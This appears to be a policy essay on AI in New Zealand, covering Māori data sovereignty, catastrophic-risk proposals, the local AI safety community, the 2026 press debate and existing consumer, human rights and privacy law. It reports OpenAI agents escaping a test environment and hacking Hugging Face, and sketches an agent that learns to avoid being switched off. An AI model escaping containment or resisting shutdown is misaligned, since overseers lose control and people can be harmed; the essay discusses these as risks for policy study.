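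In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone can download. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Te reo Māori made up 1,381 hours, or 0.2 percent, which was more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in their ten days. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) agreed that transcribing many languages with one model was ground-breaking, but objected to how OpenAI got the audio. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, picked out their main questions, including who gave the developers "the right to create a derived work from that data".

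OpenAI did not respond when Chandran asked for comment. Peter-Lucas Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, told her the station had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data. He said it was "up to Māori" whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, should speak the language.

Te Hiku's staff complain that foreign models get the language wrong and that their makers took the data without permission. The complaint about quality weakens as models improve. By July 2025 Taiuru thought that generative AI was very good at te reo Māori, although it had developed "its own dialect". That is still a risk for a language with few speakers, because learners may encounter more Māori written by machines than by people and copy the machines' mistakes. Even perfect models would not resolve the complaint about permission. A licence offers little help, since it binds people who accept its terms,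 and a company that scrapes a website usually has not accepted them.

### Māori responses to the Charter and the strategy

Taiuru's 2025 survey suggests how agencies acted on the Algorithm Charter's partnership commitment, which Māori critics had found too vague. Of the 39 bodies he surveyed, 20 had signed the Charter. Nine of these had a data governance plan that recognised Māori, six had one that did not, and five had none. An agency could consult Māori about an algorithm without such a plan, so the figures don't prove that eleven agencies broke their commitment. But 28 of all 39 bodies had no staff assigned to Māori data, so it is hard to see who at those bodies would have consulted Māori.

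A few agencies have gone further. Te Papa, the national museum, recognises Māori data governance as part of its own principles in its *AI Governance Policy* (2025).

In October 2025 Te Kāhui Raraunga called for an overhaul of the Charter, a single government-wide AI policy, an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms agencies use. Most of this would help anyone affected by a government algorithm, Māori or not. The Greens later promised something similar. Mikaere told RNZ that the aim was "not about restriction, but it's about distinction", and that New Zealand could become known for ethical AI.

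The national AI strategy omits the Treaty and, as Taiuru noted, the principles of Māori data sovereignty. Kevin Shedlock, a computer scientist at Victoria University who signed the 2025 open letter, told the Science Media Centre that any regulation should treat Māori as a Treaty partner. Otherwise, he thought, people could use AI to spread false accounts of the Treaty or deepfakes of Māori leaders. He also worried about decision-making algorithms whose developers do not understand how tribes make decisions.

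Judith Collins told Cabinet in 2024 that the danger for Māori was missing out on AI's benefits. Some Māori share this concern. Taiuru describes a claim before the Waitangi Tribunal, Wai 3550, that the Crown has done too little to help Māori into technology careers, buy from Māori suppliers and close the gap in digital access. But people who want better access to AI can also want a say in how developers build it. In an AI Forum survey that Taiuru cites, 113 of 156 respondents did not include a Māori voice in designing or developing their AI.

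### Local models or global ones, iwi or national bodies

Māori writers disagree about how much to work with large foreign companies. Jones wants communities to decide whether Apple's assistant speaks their language, and Te Hiku builds its own tools. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato is even more cautious about a synthetic voice he developed, the subject of the university's *A voice for the future*. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) reports that he does not plan to release it publicly. He wants three iwi, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, to be its guardians. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated a year of the website hosting and computing power needed to run it.

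Taiuru also wants Māori to invest in their own AI, and argues that a sovereign New Zealand model is feasible. Yet his list of data frameworks that he says companies designed with Māori communities includes ones from Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft. Working with such companies seems more practical for most purposes. An iwi that needs help with its accounts and grant applications will get more from a leading American model than from anything it could afford to build, and it can still withhold its genealogies from the model. For speech in a northern dialect, Te Hiku's experience suggests that a local model is better.

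They also disagree about whether one national framework can work. Te Kāhui Raraunga offers its Model for use across the public service. Taiuru argues that this Model, Te Mana Raraunga's principles and similar frameworks mostly fail outside academic publications, because researchers lead them without enough accountability to communities. In his survey, three public bodies were trying to implement only part of Te Kāhui Raraunga's work, while 14 had written their own frameworks. He thinks agencies do best when they fit Māori data into their existing rules with help from experts in tikanga and data. He is not neutral, because he has made his own list of workable frameworks, but the low uptake supports his view.

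Iwi have written their own frameworks too. Rangitāne o Wairarapa has nine principles, and Whakauae Research Services based its framework on a fortified village of the Ngāti Hauiti tribe. Taiuru regards writing these frameworks as an exercise of tribal authority. In an earlier article, *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021), he argued that the whole discussion had relied on European ideas of ownership. He proposed five new licences, based on Te Hiku's, that would draw more on Māori ideas.

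### Who speaks for the collective

It is not always clear who should exercise the authority that advocates claim. For Te Hiku's recordings the answer is fairly clear, because five iwi own the station and most of the speakers come from its region. The question is much harder for national databases. A woman in Auckland may have grandparents from four iwi and no contact with any of those iwi. If a hospital wants to train a model on her records, an iwi leader she has never heard of has a weak claim to decide for her.

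The Model's developers tried to include more than one kind of body. Data.govt.nz lists the Data Iwi Leaders Group, the New Zealand Māori Council and members of Te Mana Raraunga in the co-design group. Kukutai and colleagues also separate government data, which the Model covers, from iwi and hapū data, which would go into the system outside the public sector. This helps, but a national database still needs a national body, and no Māori organisation has an electoral mandate like Parliament's. Te Mana Raraunga says that those who hold data are accountable to the people it came from, but its six principles give those people no way to replace a guardian they disagree with.

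Other groups face the same difficulty. Parliament passes data laws without asking every New Zealander, and few people would conclude from this that it has no authority. Māori bodies could hold elections or let individuals opt out. Until they do, the claim to decide for everyone with Māori ancestry will remain harder to defend than a tribe's claim to its own recordings.

### Data that companies have already scraped

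Free, prior and informed consent has to come before collection, and it is too late to get it for most Māori text and speech on the web. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mmitchell proposed that OpenAI work with Māori to clarify how it could use their data, then retrain Whisper without te reo Māori and re-release it. Another user pointed out that she had posted on the page for an English-only version of Whisper.

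Retraining would be a poor remedy in any case. People have already downloaded the original model and would keep using it, and the new version would be useless to Māori speakers who wanted transcripts. OpenAI could do more good by negotiating terms for its next models, perhaps including payment and a right for Māori specialists to test them, but New Zealand's current policy would not require it to negotiate.

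Old recordings raise a consent problem for Māori organisations as well. Te Hiku's archive goes back to about 1990, and few of the people interviewed then could have agreed to their recordings being used to train a speech recogniser. Some have surely died. Te Hiku in effect answers that the speakers' own communities now look after the recordings and decide together what to do with them. This is a reasonable substitute for consent and fits Te Mana Raraunga's rule that stronger governance should make up for vaguer consent. But neither Te Hiku nor OpenAI asked every speaker, so they differ mainly in who is accountable to the speakers' families.

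### Individual privacy

The Privacy Act protects information about identifiable living people. It mostly stops applying once an agency removes names and other identifying details, and it gives tribes no rights of their own. Māori data sovereignty would help to fill this gap. Suppose a company buys anonymous health data and finds that people in a small, mostly Māori town are twice as likely to develop diabetes. If an insurer then raises premiums for the whole town, nobody there can point to a breach of privacy.

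Collective rights can also conflict with an individual's choice. Te Mana Raraunga accepts that Māori collective rights will prevail over those of individuals "in some contexts", but does not list them. A woman with a rare cancer, for example, might want to share her records with an American company that is developing a treatment, but that her iwi has refused to work with. Under the Privacy Act she could ask the hospital for her records and send them herself, and her iwi would have no clear legal way to stop her. That seems right, because the case for collective authority is much stronger when an agency or company wants to use thousands of people's records than when a person wants to use her own.

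### The objection from equal rights

David Seymour and others reject the idea that the Treaty gives Māori distinct rights in public policy. His party's Treaty Principles Bill, which Parliament voted down in April 2025, would have defined the Treaty's principles so that everyone has the same rights. In February 2026 Cabinet agreed to amend the Treaty provisions in 18 statutes. The Waitangi Tribunal found on 31 July that this decision breached Treaty principles and would marginalise Māori interests, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Waitangi Tribunal report flags violations of Treaty/Tiriti principles*. Seymour replied that the Tribunal seemed to think it was an alternative government and that "the democratically elected government is over here", according to Te Ao Māori News' *Government rejects tribunal call to halt Treaty clause review* (2026). Labour said the change would not proceed if it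 won the election.

That dispute is about Treaty clauses in general, but it matters for data. Taiuru lists five statutes that bear on both the Treaty and data, including the Data and Statistics Act 2022. If Parliament weakened the Treaty clauses in those laws, Māori would have less to rely on in court.

Applied to AI, the equal-rights argument is that a Samoan or Chinese New Zealander whose records train a hospital model has as much interest in consent and fair treatment as a Māori patient does, so a general law on both would protect everyone. This is a good argument for making registers, audits and bias tests apply to all. It doesn't answer the claim to authority, because advocates base that claim on an agreement the Crown signed with Māori chiefs, and someone who believes in equal rights can also think the state should keep its agreements.

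The two views conflict most over a veto. A Māori panel that vetoed the missed-appointments model would also stop it for the five-sixths of patients who are not Māori. The hospitals could go ahead without Māori records, but the model would then probably work worse for Māori. A right to help design the model and see the test results would avoid most of this problem, though it would fall short of the control that Te Mana Raraunga claims.

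### Catastrophic risk

The main statements of this case do not discuss catastrophic risk. Te Mana Raraunga wrote its principles in 2018, when few people in New Zealand were discussing such risk. In their introduction to the 2023 Model, Kukutai and colleagues discuss discriminatory profiling and biased facial recognition, and the most serious harm they name is online hate and extremism. Taiuru's 2025 lecture covers bias, lost jobs, the misuse of Māori music and a new form of "digital colonisation", but not engineered pandemics or loss of human control. RNZ's October 2025 report on the iwi leaders' framework mentions neither.

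## The case for acting on catastrophic risk, and who makes it in New Zealand

Guardianship, a central idea in Māori data sovereignty, also appears in the main New Zealand argument for preparing for catastrophic AI risk. Matt Boyd, who runs a small research company, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago, made that argument in *Policy Quarterly* more than two years before ChatGPT was released. *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) argues that anyone who wants to protect the country's people, culture and environment over the very long term has to understand how AI could cause a catastrophe. Boyd and Wilson thought this kind of guardianship fitted a Māori view of the world.

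### Six risks

They described six risks for which they could see no adequate policy response.

| Risk | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Erosion of democracy | Fake text and video make it so hard to tell what is true that elections produce erratic results |
| Totalitarianism | Governments and companies watch everyone, and software punishes dissent automatically |
| Violence and conflict | A swarm of autonomous weapons runs amok, or hackers use AI to shut down a power grid |
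| AI combined with other threats | A small team uses AI to make a pathogen, or AI leads one nuclear power to misread another |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches human ability | A system pursues goals that its makers specified badly, or gives one state an unbeatable advantage |
| Unknown risks | New technologies interact in ways nobody predicted |

This is a broad idea of catastrophe. A country can recover from an election spoiled by fake videos, so that risk seems a weaker reason for emergency planning than an engineered pandemic.

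In their pandemic scenario, Boyd and Wilson imagined five scientists who tinker in a laboratory for a year, with help from machine learning, and cause a disaster by accident or on purpose. They cited a survey that put the chance of human extinction from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 2 percent. That number shouldn't carry much weight, because the survey dates from 2008 and collected people's guesses. The mechanism is more persuasive, because very few people now have both the skill to make a new pathogen and the wish to release it, and if a model supplied the skill, a person would need only the wish.

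They were calmer about AGI, writing that concerns about it were "not particularly pressing now", although they cited a survey in which experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. They asked policymakers to at least agree on when to start thinking about it, and on which signals should make them start sooner. The national AI strategy, published five years later, contains no such timetable or list of signals.

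Some of their examples have aged badly, including a text generator that OpenAI had considered too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI released the full version in late 2019, it did little damage, and any free chatbot now writes far better. Their warning about deepfakes has held up much better, since Labour and ACT both now want to ban sexual deepfakes.

### A $25 million unit

Boyd and Wilson wanted a permanent unit in the public service to study these risks and advise ministers. It could sit in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the foreign ministry or MBIE, but it would need some independence and a mix of AI engineers, biotechnology experts, historians and ethicists. They suggested spending about 0.01 percent of GDP on AI and other catastrophic risks together, or roughly $25 million in the first year, which is about $5 per New Zealander. Labour later proposed an Office of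 AI in the Prime Minister's department, but with no new money and a much longer list of ordinary tasks.

The unit would read research from overseas institutes, work out what it meant for New Zealand, and estimate how likely and how harmful each risk was. It would also run table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary disaster. For example, they might learn that someone has used an AI model to make a virus and released it in Europe, and have a day to decide whether to close the border. They would find out who has the legal power to close it and which medicines would run out first. Boyd and Wilson also proposed sending officials to work at research centres abroad, among which they included OpenAI.

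They thought a small state could also help with diplomacy. New Zealand had opposed nuclear weapons and had just led the Christchurch Call, a 2019 agreement against terrorist content online. They had warned that AI could lead to totalitarianism, yet they wrote that preventing a catastrophe might require "some degree of intrusive surveillance" in fields such as biotechnology and military AI. Checking who orders custom DNA is far less intrusive than watching every citizen, but they did not explain where they would set the limit.

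They wanted the government to put someone in charge before doing any of this. They quoted Tom Barraclough, a technology policy researcher, who had told a newspaper in 2019, "It's not clear who is responsible in government for anticipating these issues". Seven years later, David Seymour was still suggesting that someone in government should monitor developments overseas.

Whether $25 million is good value depends on what the unit could change. If the government will spend $5 million to save a life, the unit has to save an average of five lives a year. It would do that if it cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 50,000 New Zealanders, about 1 percent of the population, from, say, 0.50 percent to 0.49 percent. A few dozen people in Wellington have almost no influence over whether an American model helps someone make a virus, but they could do much more about what happens in New Zealand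 afterwards.

### Surviving a catastrophe

Much of Boyd and Wilson's later work addresses that second problem. They had already studied island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics, and in 2022 they published a paper on how likely New Zealand would be to collapse after a global catastrophe. That year Boyd introduced the Aotearoa New Zealand Catastrophe Resilience Project, which has focused on nuclear war and the loss of trade that would follow.

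Boyd explained the approach in comments on a web forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. One of his examples was diesel. Another forum member had cited research suggesting that New Zealand could feed its people through a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. Boyd replied that this depended on having fuel for farm machinery, and New Zealand imports all its refined fuel. Without diesel and imported fertiliser, farmers would grow much less food and struggle to get it to the cities. He thought a surprisingly small amount of locally made biofuel could avert a famine if the country kept it for farming and moving food.

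An AI safety campaigner and a resilience researcher can worry about the same pandemic but ask the government for different things. The campaigner wants companies to test models and refuse to release dangerous ones, while the researcher wants biofuel, food plans and a border that can close quickly, all of which New Zealand can arrange without any foreign company's agreement. If the yearly chance of the pandemic were 0.5 percent, a plan that cut deaths from 50,000 to 40,000 would save an average of 50 lives a year, ten times the number needed to justify the $25 million unit.

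Boyd thinks that many, perhaps most, of the ways AI could lead to human extinction involve other disasters, such as pandemics, nuclear war or failures of infrastructure and food production. He therefore advised against putting all resources into "solving AI", and treats resilience as a hedge in case that fails. He also concedes that the main drawback of preparing for a great-power war is that it does nothing to prevent the enormous harm elsewhere. A New Zealander who cares as much about people in India as about people at home should probably put much more weight on prevention than the national sums suggest.

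Preparation also works much better against some disasters than others. Distance and stored fuel help against a virus that travels with people or a war in the northern hemisphere, but they would help far less against an AI system that nobody could control and that could reach New Zealand over the internet.

### The Christchurch group

The organised community is recent and small. In 2025, 70 people came to the country's first effective altruism summit, at the University of Otago's medical school in Christchurch. Half of them lived in the city, a quarter came from Wellington and 12 percent from Auckland. The summit covered global poverty and animal welfare as well as AI. AI governance and economic development tied as attendees' most popular interests beforehand, though fewer than half chose either one. The day before the summit, Greg Sadler of the Australian policy group Good Ancestors ran a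 three-hour exercise based on a scenario in which AI advances very quickly. At the summit, David Denkenberger gave a talk about feeding everyone after a global catastrophe.

The summit led to the Christchurch AI Risk and Ethics Community, which holds talks and meetups. By 2026 the group had more than 350 "active members" and had run over 25 events in six months, according to AI Safety ANZ (AISANZ), the nonprofit that supports it. "Active" seems generous, since joining an online group usually takes only a click. One talk, about estimating how likely AI security incidents are, had six people signed up, though registration was optional and more may have watched. The group probably has dozens of regular participants rather than hundreds.

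The group's remit is wider than catastrophic risk. Its self-description mentions biased hiring software, self-driving car accidents and privacy breaches, as well as the race between countries to build powerful AI. It directs newcomers to a two-hour course on the future of AI and to a petition asking the government to regulate the technology. "AI safety" can refer to everyday harms or to catastrophic risk, and someone could join because of either, so the membership figure is a poor measure of concern about human extinction.

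Emma Humphrey, AISANZ's community lead for New Zealand, is an example of this overlap. In 2023 she won a £100,000 British innovation prize for research on fairness in software that screens CVs, which addresses a present harm. AISANZ also paid her to work part-time organising a conference on AI safety. In the six months before it sought donations for the event, she held more than 60 meetings with academics and policy people.

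### The first AI safety conference

AI Safety Australia & New Zealand (AISANZ) planned a two-day conference for 2026 at an innovation centre in Christchurch, and described it as New Zealand's first on AI safety. In *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026*, it invited researchers, officials, business leaders, journalists and teachers to apply. The first day was for learning about the risks, with lectures, documentaries and short talks on topics ranging from bioterrorism and the testing of AI models to productivity and bias. On the second day, participants would work on problems specific to New Zealand and run some of the sessions themselves.

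AISANZ put $4,900 towards the event, in addition to Humphrey's pay. This covered $2,000 for the venue, $900 for insurance and $2,000 for speakers' and volunteers' tickets. It asked donors for another $8,000 to bring 16 academics, policy specialists and researchers from elsewhere in the country, at about $500 each. Some of them worked for agencies that had stopped paying for conferences. AISANZ warned that without the grants, the event would be mostly a Christchurch meetup. When it made the request, 13 people had signed up and ticket sales had raised $1,970.

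AI Safety ANZ's goals included two research papers by people from different institutions within six months, and a formal briefing on AI risk to a body such as MBIE. It planned to survey participants six to twelve months after the event, so results are unlikely before late 2026.

It also hoped for a new academic working group at Otago's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy or Victoria University's Centre for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, which suggests it did not think either had one. AISANZ was already working with academics at the University of Canterbury to find speakers. The conference was meant to help master's and doctoral students move into AI safety jobs, but many of those jobs are overseas, so a successful conference could leave New Zealand with fewer people working on the subject.

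AISANZ argued in its request for donations that New Zealand could show other countries how to adopt risky technologies safely. It pointed out that Parliament banned military-style semi-automatic guns less than 30 days after the 2019 attack on two Christchurch mosques. The ban shows that Parliament can move fast, but it did so only after a gunman had killed 51 people.

### How the subject reached the national press

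New Zealand media had covered the subject before September 2026. RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) was an interview with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, who believes that AI smarter than people would be impossible to control. Such interviews were occasional, and none set off a political argument.

In early September Jacob Coxon, four months into a job at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, warned on X that AI could end humanity. His posts drew 142 million views, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". That weekend Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to slow down. He proposed independent safety evaluators, common standards among companies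 and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns.

People took the warnings more seriously because experimental AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

New Zealand outlets responded within days. The Science Media Centre asked local experts whether the world should slow down. On 16 September RNZ's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026) set out the warnings and the objections to them. In *Should we really be worried about AI ending humankind?*, published the same day on the news site The Spinoff, Gleason (2026) explained that some people fear losing control of AI because developers had moved from chatbots towards agents that act more independently.

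Barraclough founded a think tank called the Brainbox Institute and now also has a technology start-up. *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle* (Manhire, 2026) quotes him on why AI doesn't need evil intentions to be dangerous. He said AI is good at using computers, and computers run hospitals, banks, cars and power stations, so this ability matters more than it would in a farming society with hand tools.

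His proposals aimed more at resilience than at slowing AI down. He wanted people and businesses to understand the tools they use, and somebody to be accountable for AI nationally. He also wanted to know whether New Zealand has enough computers onshore to keep AI running if something cut its internet cables. Each hospital or firm that comes to depend on foreign AI has more to lose in a disaster that cuts the country off, a problem that Boyd's diesel example leaves out.

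Andrew Lensen, who organised the 2025 open letter on regulation, took the worst risks more seriously than his earlier work might suggest. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?*, Tribe (2026) reports his view that an AI institute would prepare New Zealand for existing harms and for "emerging or existential ones". He complained that people had split into those who expect extinction and those who think it is all hype. Cassandra Mudgway, his co-author on the open letter, still wanted to put present harms first.

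### The sceptics

RNZ reported three objections, all from North American commentators. Milton Mueller, a public policy professor at Georgia Tech, said starting with the destruction of humanity "completely diverts attention away from human agency", as if the machine itself were going to cause the problems.

Barraclough accepts Mueller's point about agency but is still worried. When an AI agent goes wrong, he says, "somebody, somewhere hit the enter key", and before that, people chose the model, its safeguards and how to supervise it. He wants those people held accountable. But a company can be fully responsible for a disaster it failed to foresee, as the owners of a chemical plant that explodes usually are. Mueller's objection is a good reason to write laws about companies rather than machines, but it doesn't make a disaster less likely.

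Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher, called talk of extinction a distraction from real problems such as climate change and job losses. That could easily be true for ministers, who have time for only a few AI meetings a year. Boyd had answered a similar objection by writing that people in 1990 could care about air pollution that was already killing people, 1.5 degrees of warming and 6 degrees of warming, all at once. He thought that talking only about extinction alienates too many people, and that talking only about bias leaves out the worst outcomes. He would start with catastrophes that kill 1 percent of people, because governments already care about those.

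The writer Cory Doctorow made the most cynical objection, that companies exaggerate the danger of their products to attract investors and that anyone who repeats the stories helps them. Lensen shared some of this suspicion, and added that large companies might want rules that keep out new competitors. The objection is partly right, since a chief executive who warns about his own product does deserve some distrust. But Boyd and Wilson made much the same argument about the danger in 2020, when they had no AI model to sell, and suspicion about companies' motives doesn't rebut their reasons.

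Doctorow also called language models "a very sophisticated word-guessing programme", which describes fairly well how companies first train them. But a system that guesses the right commands can break into a computer, whether or not anyone would call it alive. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a Californian nonprofit, told RNZ that the world was lucky to get a warning like the attack on Hugging Face before anyone was badly hurt. The attack is decent evidence that a company can lose control of a model it is testing, though it doesn't show that AI will kill everyone.

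### Simon Wilson's question

The journalist Simon Wilson, who is not the Wilson who writes with Boyd, published *Why aren't our politicians worried about AI?* in his newsletter on 17 September (Wilson, 2026). He argues that AI systems have begun to improve themselves, that each improvement speeds up the next, and that machines that no longer need people might decide to get rid of them. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent.

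The last step is the weak one, and Simon Wilson supports it mostly with films and the idea that machines would find people an inefficient use of resources. Boyd and Wilson's version, in which designers specify a goal badly, is easier to defend. For example, a company might reward an agent for finishing tasks. Being switched off would stop it finishing them, so a capable enough agent could learn to avoid being switched off without disliking people. In an earlier debate, Boyd complained that advocates skip such steps, and that their case still came down to "exponential curve, panic panic" and hand-waving. Simon Wilson acknowledges that most experts doubt AI will keep improving at a steady exponential rate.

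During the 2023 election campaign, *Why ignoring the threat of AI puts everyone at risk* (2023), a comment article from Victoria University of Wellington, had already called AI an elephant in the room that politicians seemed keen to ignore. The broadcaster Guyon Espiner, who interviewed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, complained more generally of a "collective shrug" and compared it to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore an approaching comet.

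In 2026, New Zealand's leaders talked about AI mostly as something to use. In interest.co.nz's *Unpacking AI*, Christopher Luxon called it "a massive opportunity". The Spinoff reported that in August he told business owners in Rotorua to use Claude and to disrupt themselves before global events did. When Labour (2026) launched its AI plan on 9 September, Chris Hipkins talked about cutting hospital paperwork and not letting big technology companies decide the country's future. In fairness, Labour must have written the plan before Coxon's warning spread.

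Labour's Reuben Davidson discussed what the financial news site interest.co.nz called "overseas panic about AI's threat to humanity". The site's headline for the interview referred to a "far more engaged and proactive approach" in other countries, which sounds more like a complaint about New Zealand's government than a view on extinction. The government's closest response was probably Penny Simmonds's warning in October against regulating "hypothetical scenarios".

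Barraclough thought some public servants were doing extraordinary things with AI, but saw little sign of that knowledge among senior officials or politicians. "I can't point to the MP who can keep up with it", he told Manhire. That would explain some of the silence. So would the fact that an MP who agrees that AI might kill everyone has to say what New Zealand would do about it, and there is no good short answer. Boyd's concrete scenarios would be harder to avoid, because a minister can reasonably decline to guess the odds of human extinction but should be able to say how long the country's farms could run if a cyberattack stopped fuel imports.

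## Does existing law cover harms from AI?

The case for light-touch policy depends on the factual claim that general laws already cover most of the harm AI can do. This is hard to judge in the abstract, because a legal ban only helps someone who has been harmed if they can get evidence and somebody has the power to put things right. The table applies the claim to five cases.

| Case | Main law | Who enforces it | What the victim must show | Remedy |
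|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot invents a refund policy | Fair Trading Act 1986 | Commerce Commission, or the customer herself | The answer misled her and cost her money | Refund or damages |
| Hiring software marks down Māori applicants | Human Rights Act 1993 | Human Rights Commission mediates, then a tribunal decides | The software put Māori at a disadvantage | Settlement or damages |
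| A supermarket scans shoppers' faces | Privacy Act 2020 and its biometric code | Privacy Commissioner, then a tribunal | The shop broke a rule and harmed her | Settlement or damages |
| Someone posts a fake nude of a woman | Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 | Netsafe, the police and the courts | For a conviction, that the poster meant to harm her and did | Removal or a conviction |
| A foreign model can help someone make a virus | None that covers the capability | Nobody | Not applicable | None before the harm |

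### A chatbot that gets the refund policy wrong

Suppose a woman buys a $900 fridge because the shop's chatbot tells her she can return it within 60 days. The real limit is 14 days, and the staff refuse to take it back when she tries to return it after a month. Section 9 of the *Fair Trading Act 1986* bans misleading conduct in trade. It does not mention intent, so she need not show that anyone at the shop knew what the chatbot had told her. She has to prove what the chatbot said and that she lost money as a result. A screenshot would be enough to prove what it said. The Disputes Tribunal, which hears small claims, can order a refund or damages of up to $60,000, and she has three years to apply.

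The shop could not defend the customer's claim for her money by showing that it reasonably relied on information from the chatbot's supplier, because the Act allows that defence only in prosecutions. The shop's terms and conditions would not protect it either, because consumers cannot sign away the Act's protection. A clear warning right beside the chatbot's answer might help the shop more, since the customer would find it harder to show that the answer misled her.

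The Commerce Commission took the same view in its guidance of 18 November 2026. A firm can be liable if its chatbot promises a refund policy the firm does not offer, even if the firm bought the chatbot from someone else, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). The guidance also covers invented reviews, fake celebrity endorsements, and "ghost shops", websites that use AI-generated content to pass as local retailers. A café that asks an AI tool to describe its eggs still has to know whether they are free range. The Commission made no new law, and it said that it does not regulate AI tools or systems themselves.

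A court could disagree with the Commerce Commission's reading, but that seems unlikely. The Commission's *Navigating the rise of AI* (2025) points to a Canadian case with very similar facts, though the decision does not bind anyone in New Zealand. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger the wrong rules for discounted bereavement fares, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay damages.

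The penalties are weaker, at most $600,000 per breach, which might barely affect a large retailer, although penalties for separate breaches can add up. In August 2026 the District Court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay $1,104,000 for conduct that included staff posting reviews without disclosing their employer. The government had announced plans to raise the maximum for companies to at least $5 million and to let the Commission prove most breaches to the lower civil standard (HGM Legal's *Consumer law update 2025*). In November 2026 the Commission still listed the $600,000 maximum.

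Pricing software is a harder case for existing law. If two rival petrol stations agree to let one program set their prices, they have formed a cartel under the Commerce Act. But they might each buy the same program without knowing that it coordinates their prices. In its 2025 paper, the Commerce Commission thought it only "arguable" that they would then be liable, on the theory that the program acts as their agent. The Commission had seen no evidence of this happening in New Zealand, so the theory may go untested for some time.

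### Hiring software that nobody can check

The Human Rights Act bans employers from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. It also covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage one of these groups without a good reason. An employer can therefore break the law by using biased software, even if nobody told the software to consider race. In *New Zealand releases 'Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses'*, the law firm Duncan Cotterill lists human rights law among the laws that firms using AI must follow.

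Such discrimination is hard to prove, as in the earlier example of biased rental software. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people apply for jobs at a supermarket chain, and 200 of them are Māori. The software shortlists 160 of the 800 other applicants, or 20 percent, but only 24 of the Māori applicants, or 12 percent. At the 20 percent rate, it would have shortlisted 40 Māori applicants, so 16 people missed out on an interview because of the bias. But the software rejected 176 Māori applicants, and none of them can tell whether they are among the 16.

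Seeing the pattern requires the results for all 1,000 people, which only the chain and perhaps its supplier have. A rejected applicant can use the Privacy Act to ask for information about herself, but not about the other 999. She may not know that software read her application. Michael Daubs told the Science Media Centre that companies already use AI to help vet job applications, and that these tools may affect people without their knowledge.

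Employment law and the Fair Trading Act don't fill the gap. Strydom (2026) notes in *What the Commerce Commission's Guidance Means for Employers* that the guidance does not mention employees. He argues that employment law already holds employers responsible for dismissals, warnings and restructures, however they reach the decision. This gives employees some protection, but an applicant rejected by software never became an employee. The Fair Trading Act bans misleading people about a job's terms or availability, but a biased rejection usually doesn't do that.

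The government is right that discrimination by software is already illegal, but that probably helps the 16 people very little unless Parliament also requires someone to test the results for bias.

### Facial recognition in the supermarket

From 8 February to 7 September 2024, Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket group, tested facial recognition in 25 stores to keep out people who had previously caused trouble. Cameras scanned each shopper's face, and software turned it into a digital map and compared it with a watchlist. Michael Webster, the Privacy Commissioner, ran an inquiry alongside the trial to find out how far the system intruded on privacy, whether it complied with the Privacy Act, and whether it reduced serious crime significantly more than less intrusive methods.

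The system scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat visits, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). It deleted 99.999 percent of the scans within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, or about one for every 130,000 scans. Of those alerts, 1,208 were confirmed matches. An average store would have had an alert about every three days.

Webster found that the trial complied with the Act, although the intrusion was high. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, he also concluded that the trial had reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. He warned that other businesses would have to set up their systems carefully to stay within the law.

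The remaining 534 alerts, nearly a third, were not confirmed matches. Employees are meant to catch the software's mistakes by checking each alert, so this is not a count of innocent people accused, but a shopper's protection depends on a busy employee looking properly. Sagen argued in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, that the inquiry's own report had found serious accuracy problems. Questions also remained about bias against Māori and Pacific people, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. The totals can't settle those questions because they don't show whether errors were spread evenly across shoppers or mostly involved Māori.

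Webster then used his power under the Privacy Act to issue a stricter, binding Biometric Processing Privacy Code. It applied to new systems from 3 November 2025, and organisations that already used biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Biometric Processing Privacy Code*). The Code has the same legal force as the Act's general privacy principles, which it replaces when software automatically processes people's faces, fingerprints or other biometric information. A shop using biometrics must now assess whether the technology works and is proportionate to the problem, adopt safeguards and tell people about it (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, *Privacy Commissioner announces new rules for biometrics*, 2025). The Commissioner has to review the Code by November 2028 (Russell McVeagh, *New biometrics code to come into effect in November 2025*).

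If staff wrongly treat a shopper as a thief, she can complain to the Commissioner, who will usually try to arrange a settlement. If that fails, she can seek damages, including for humiliation, at the Human Rights Review Tribunal. The Commissioner can order a shop to comply, but the Act has no civil fines for breaking the rules. Successive Commissioners have asked for such fines. Without them, a large chain that ignored the Code would risk little more than bad publicity and some compensation.

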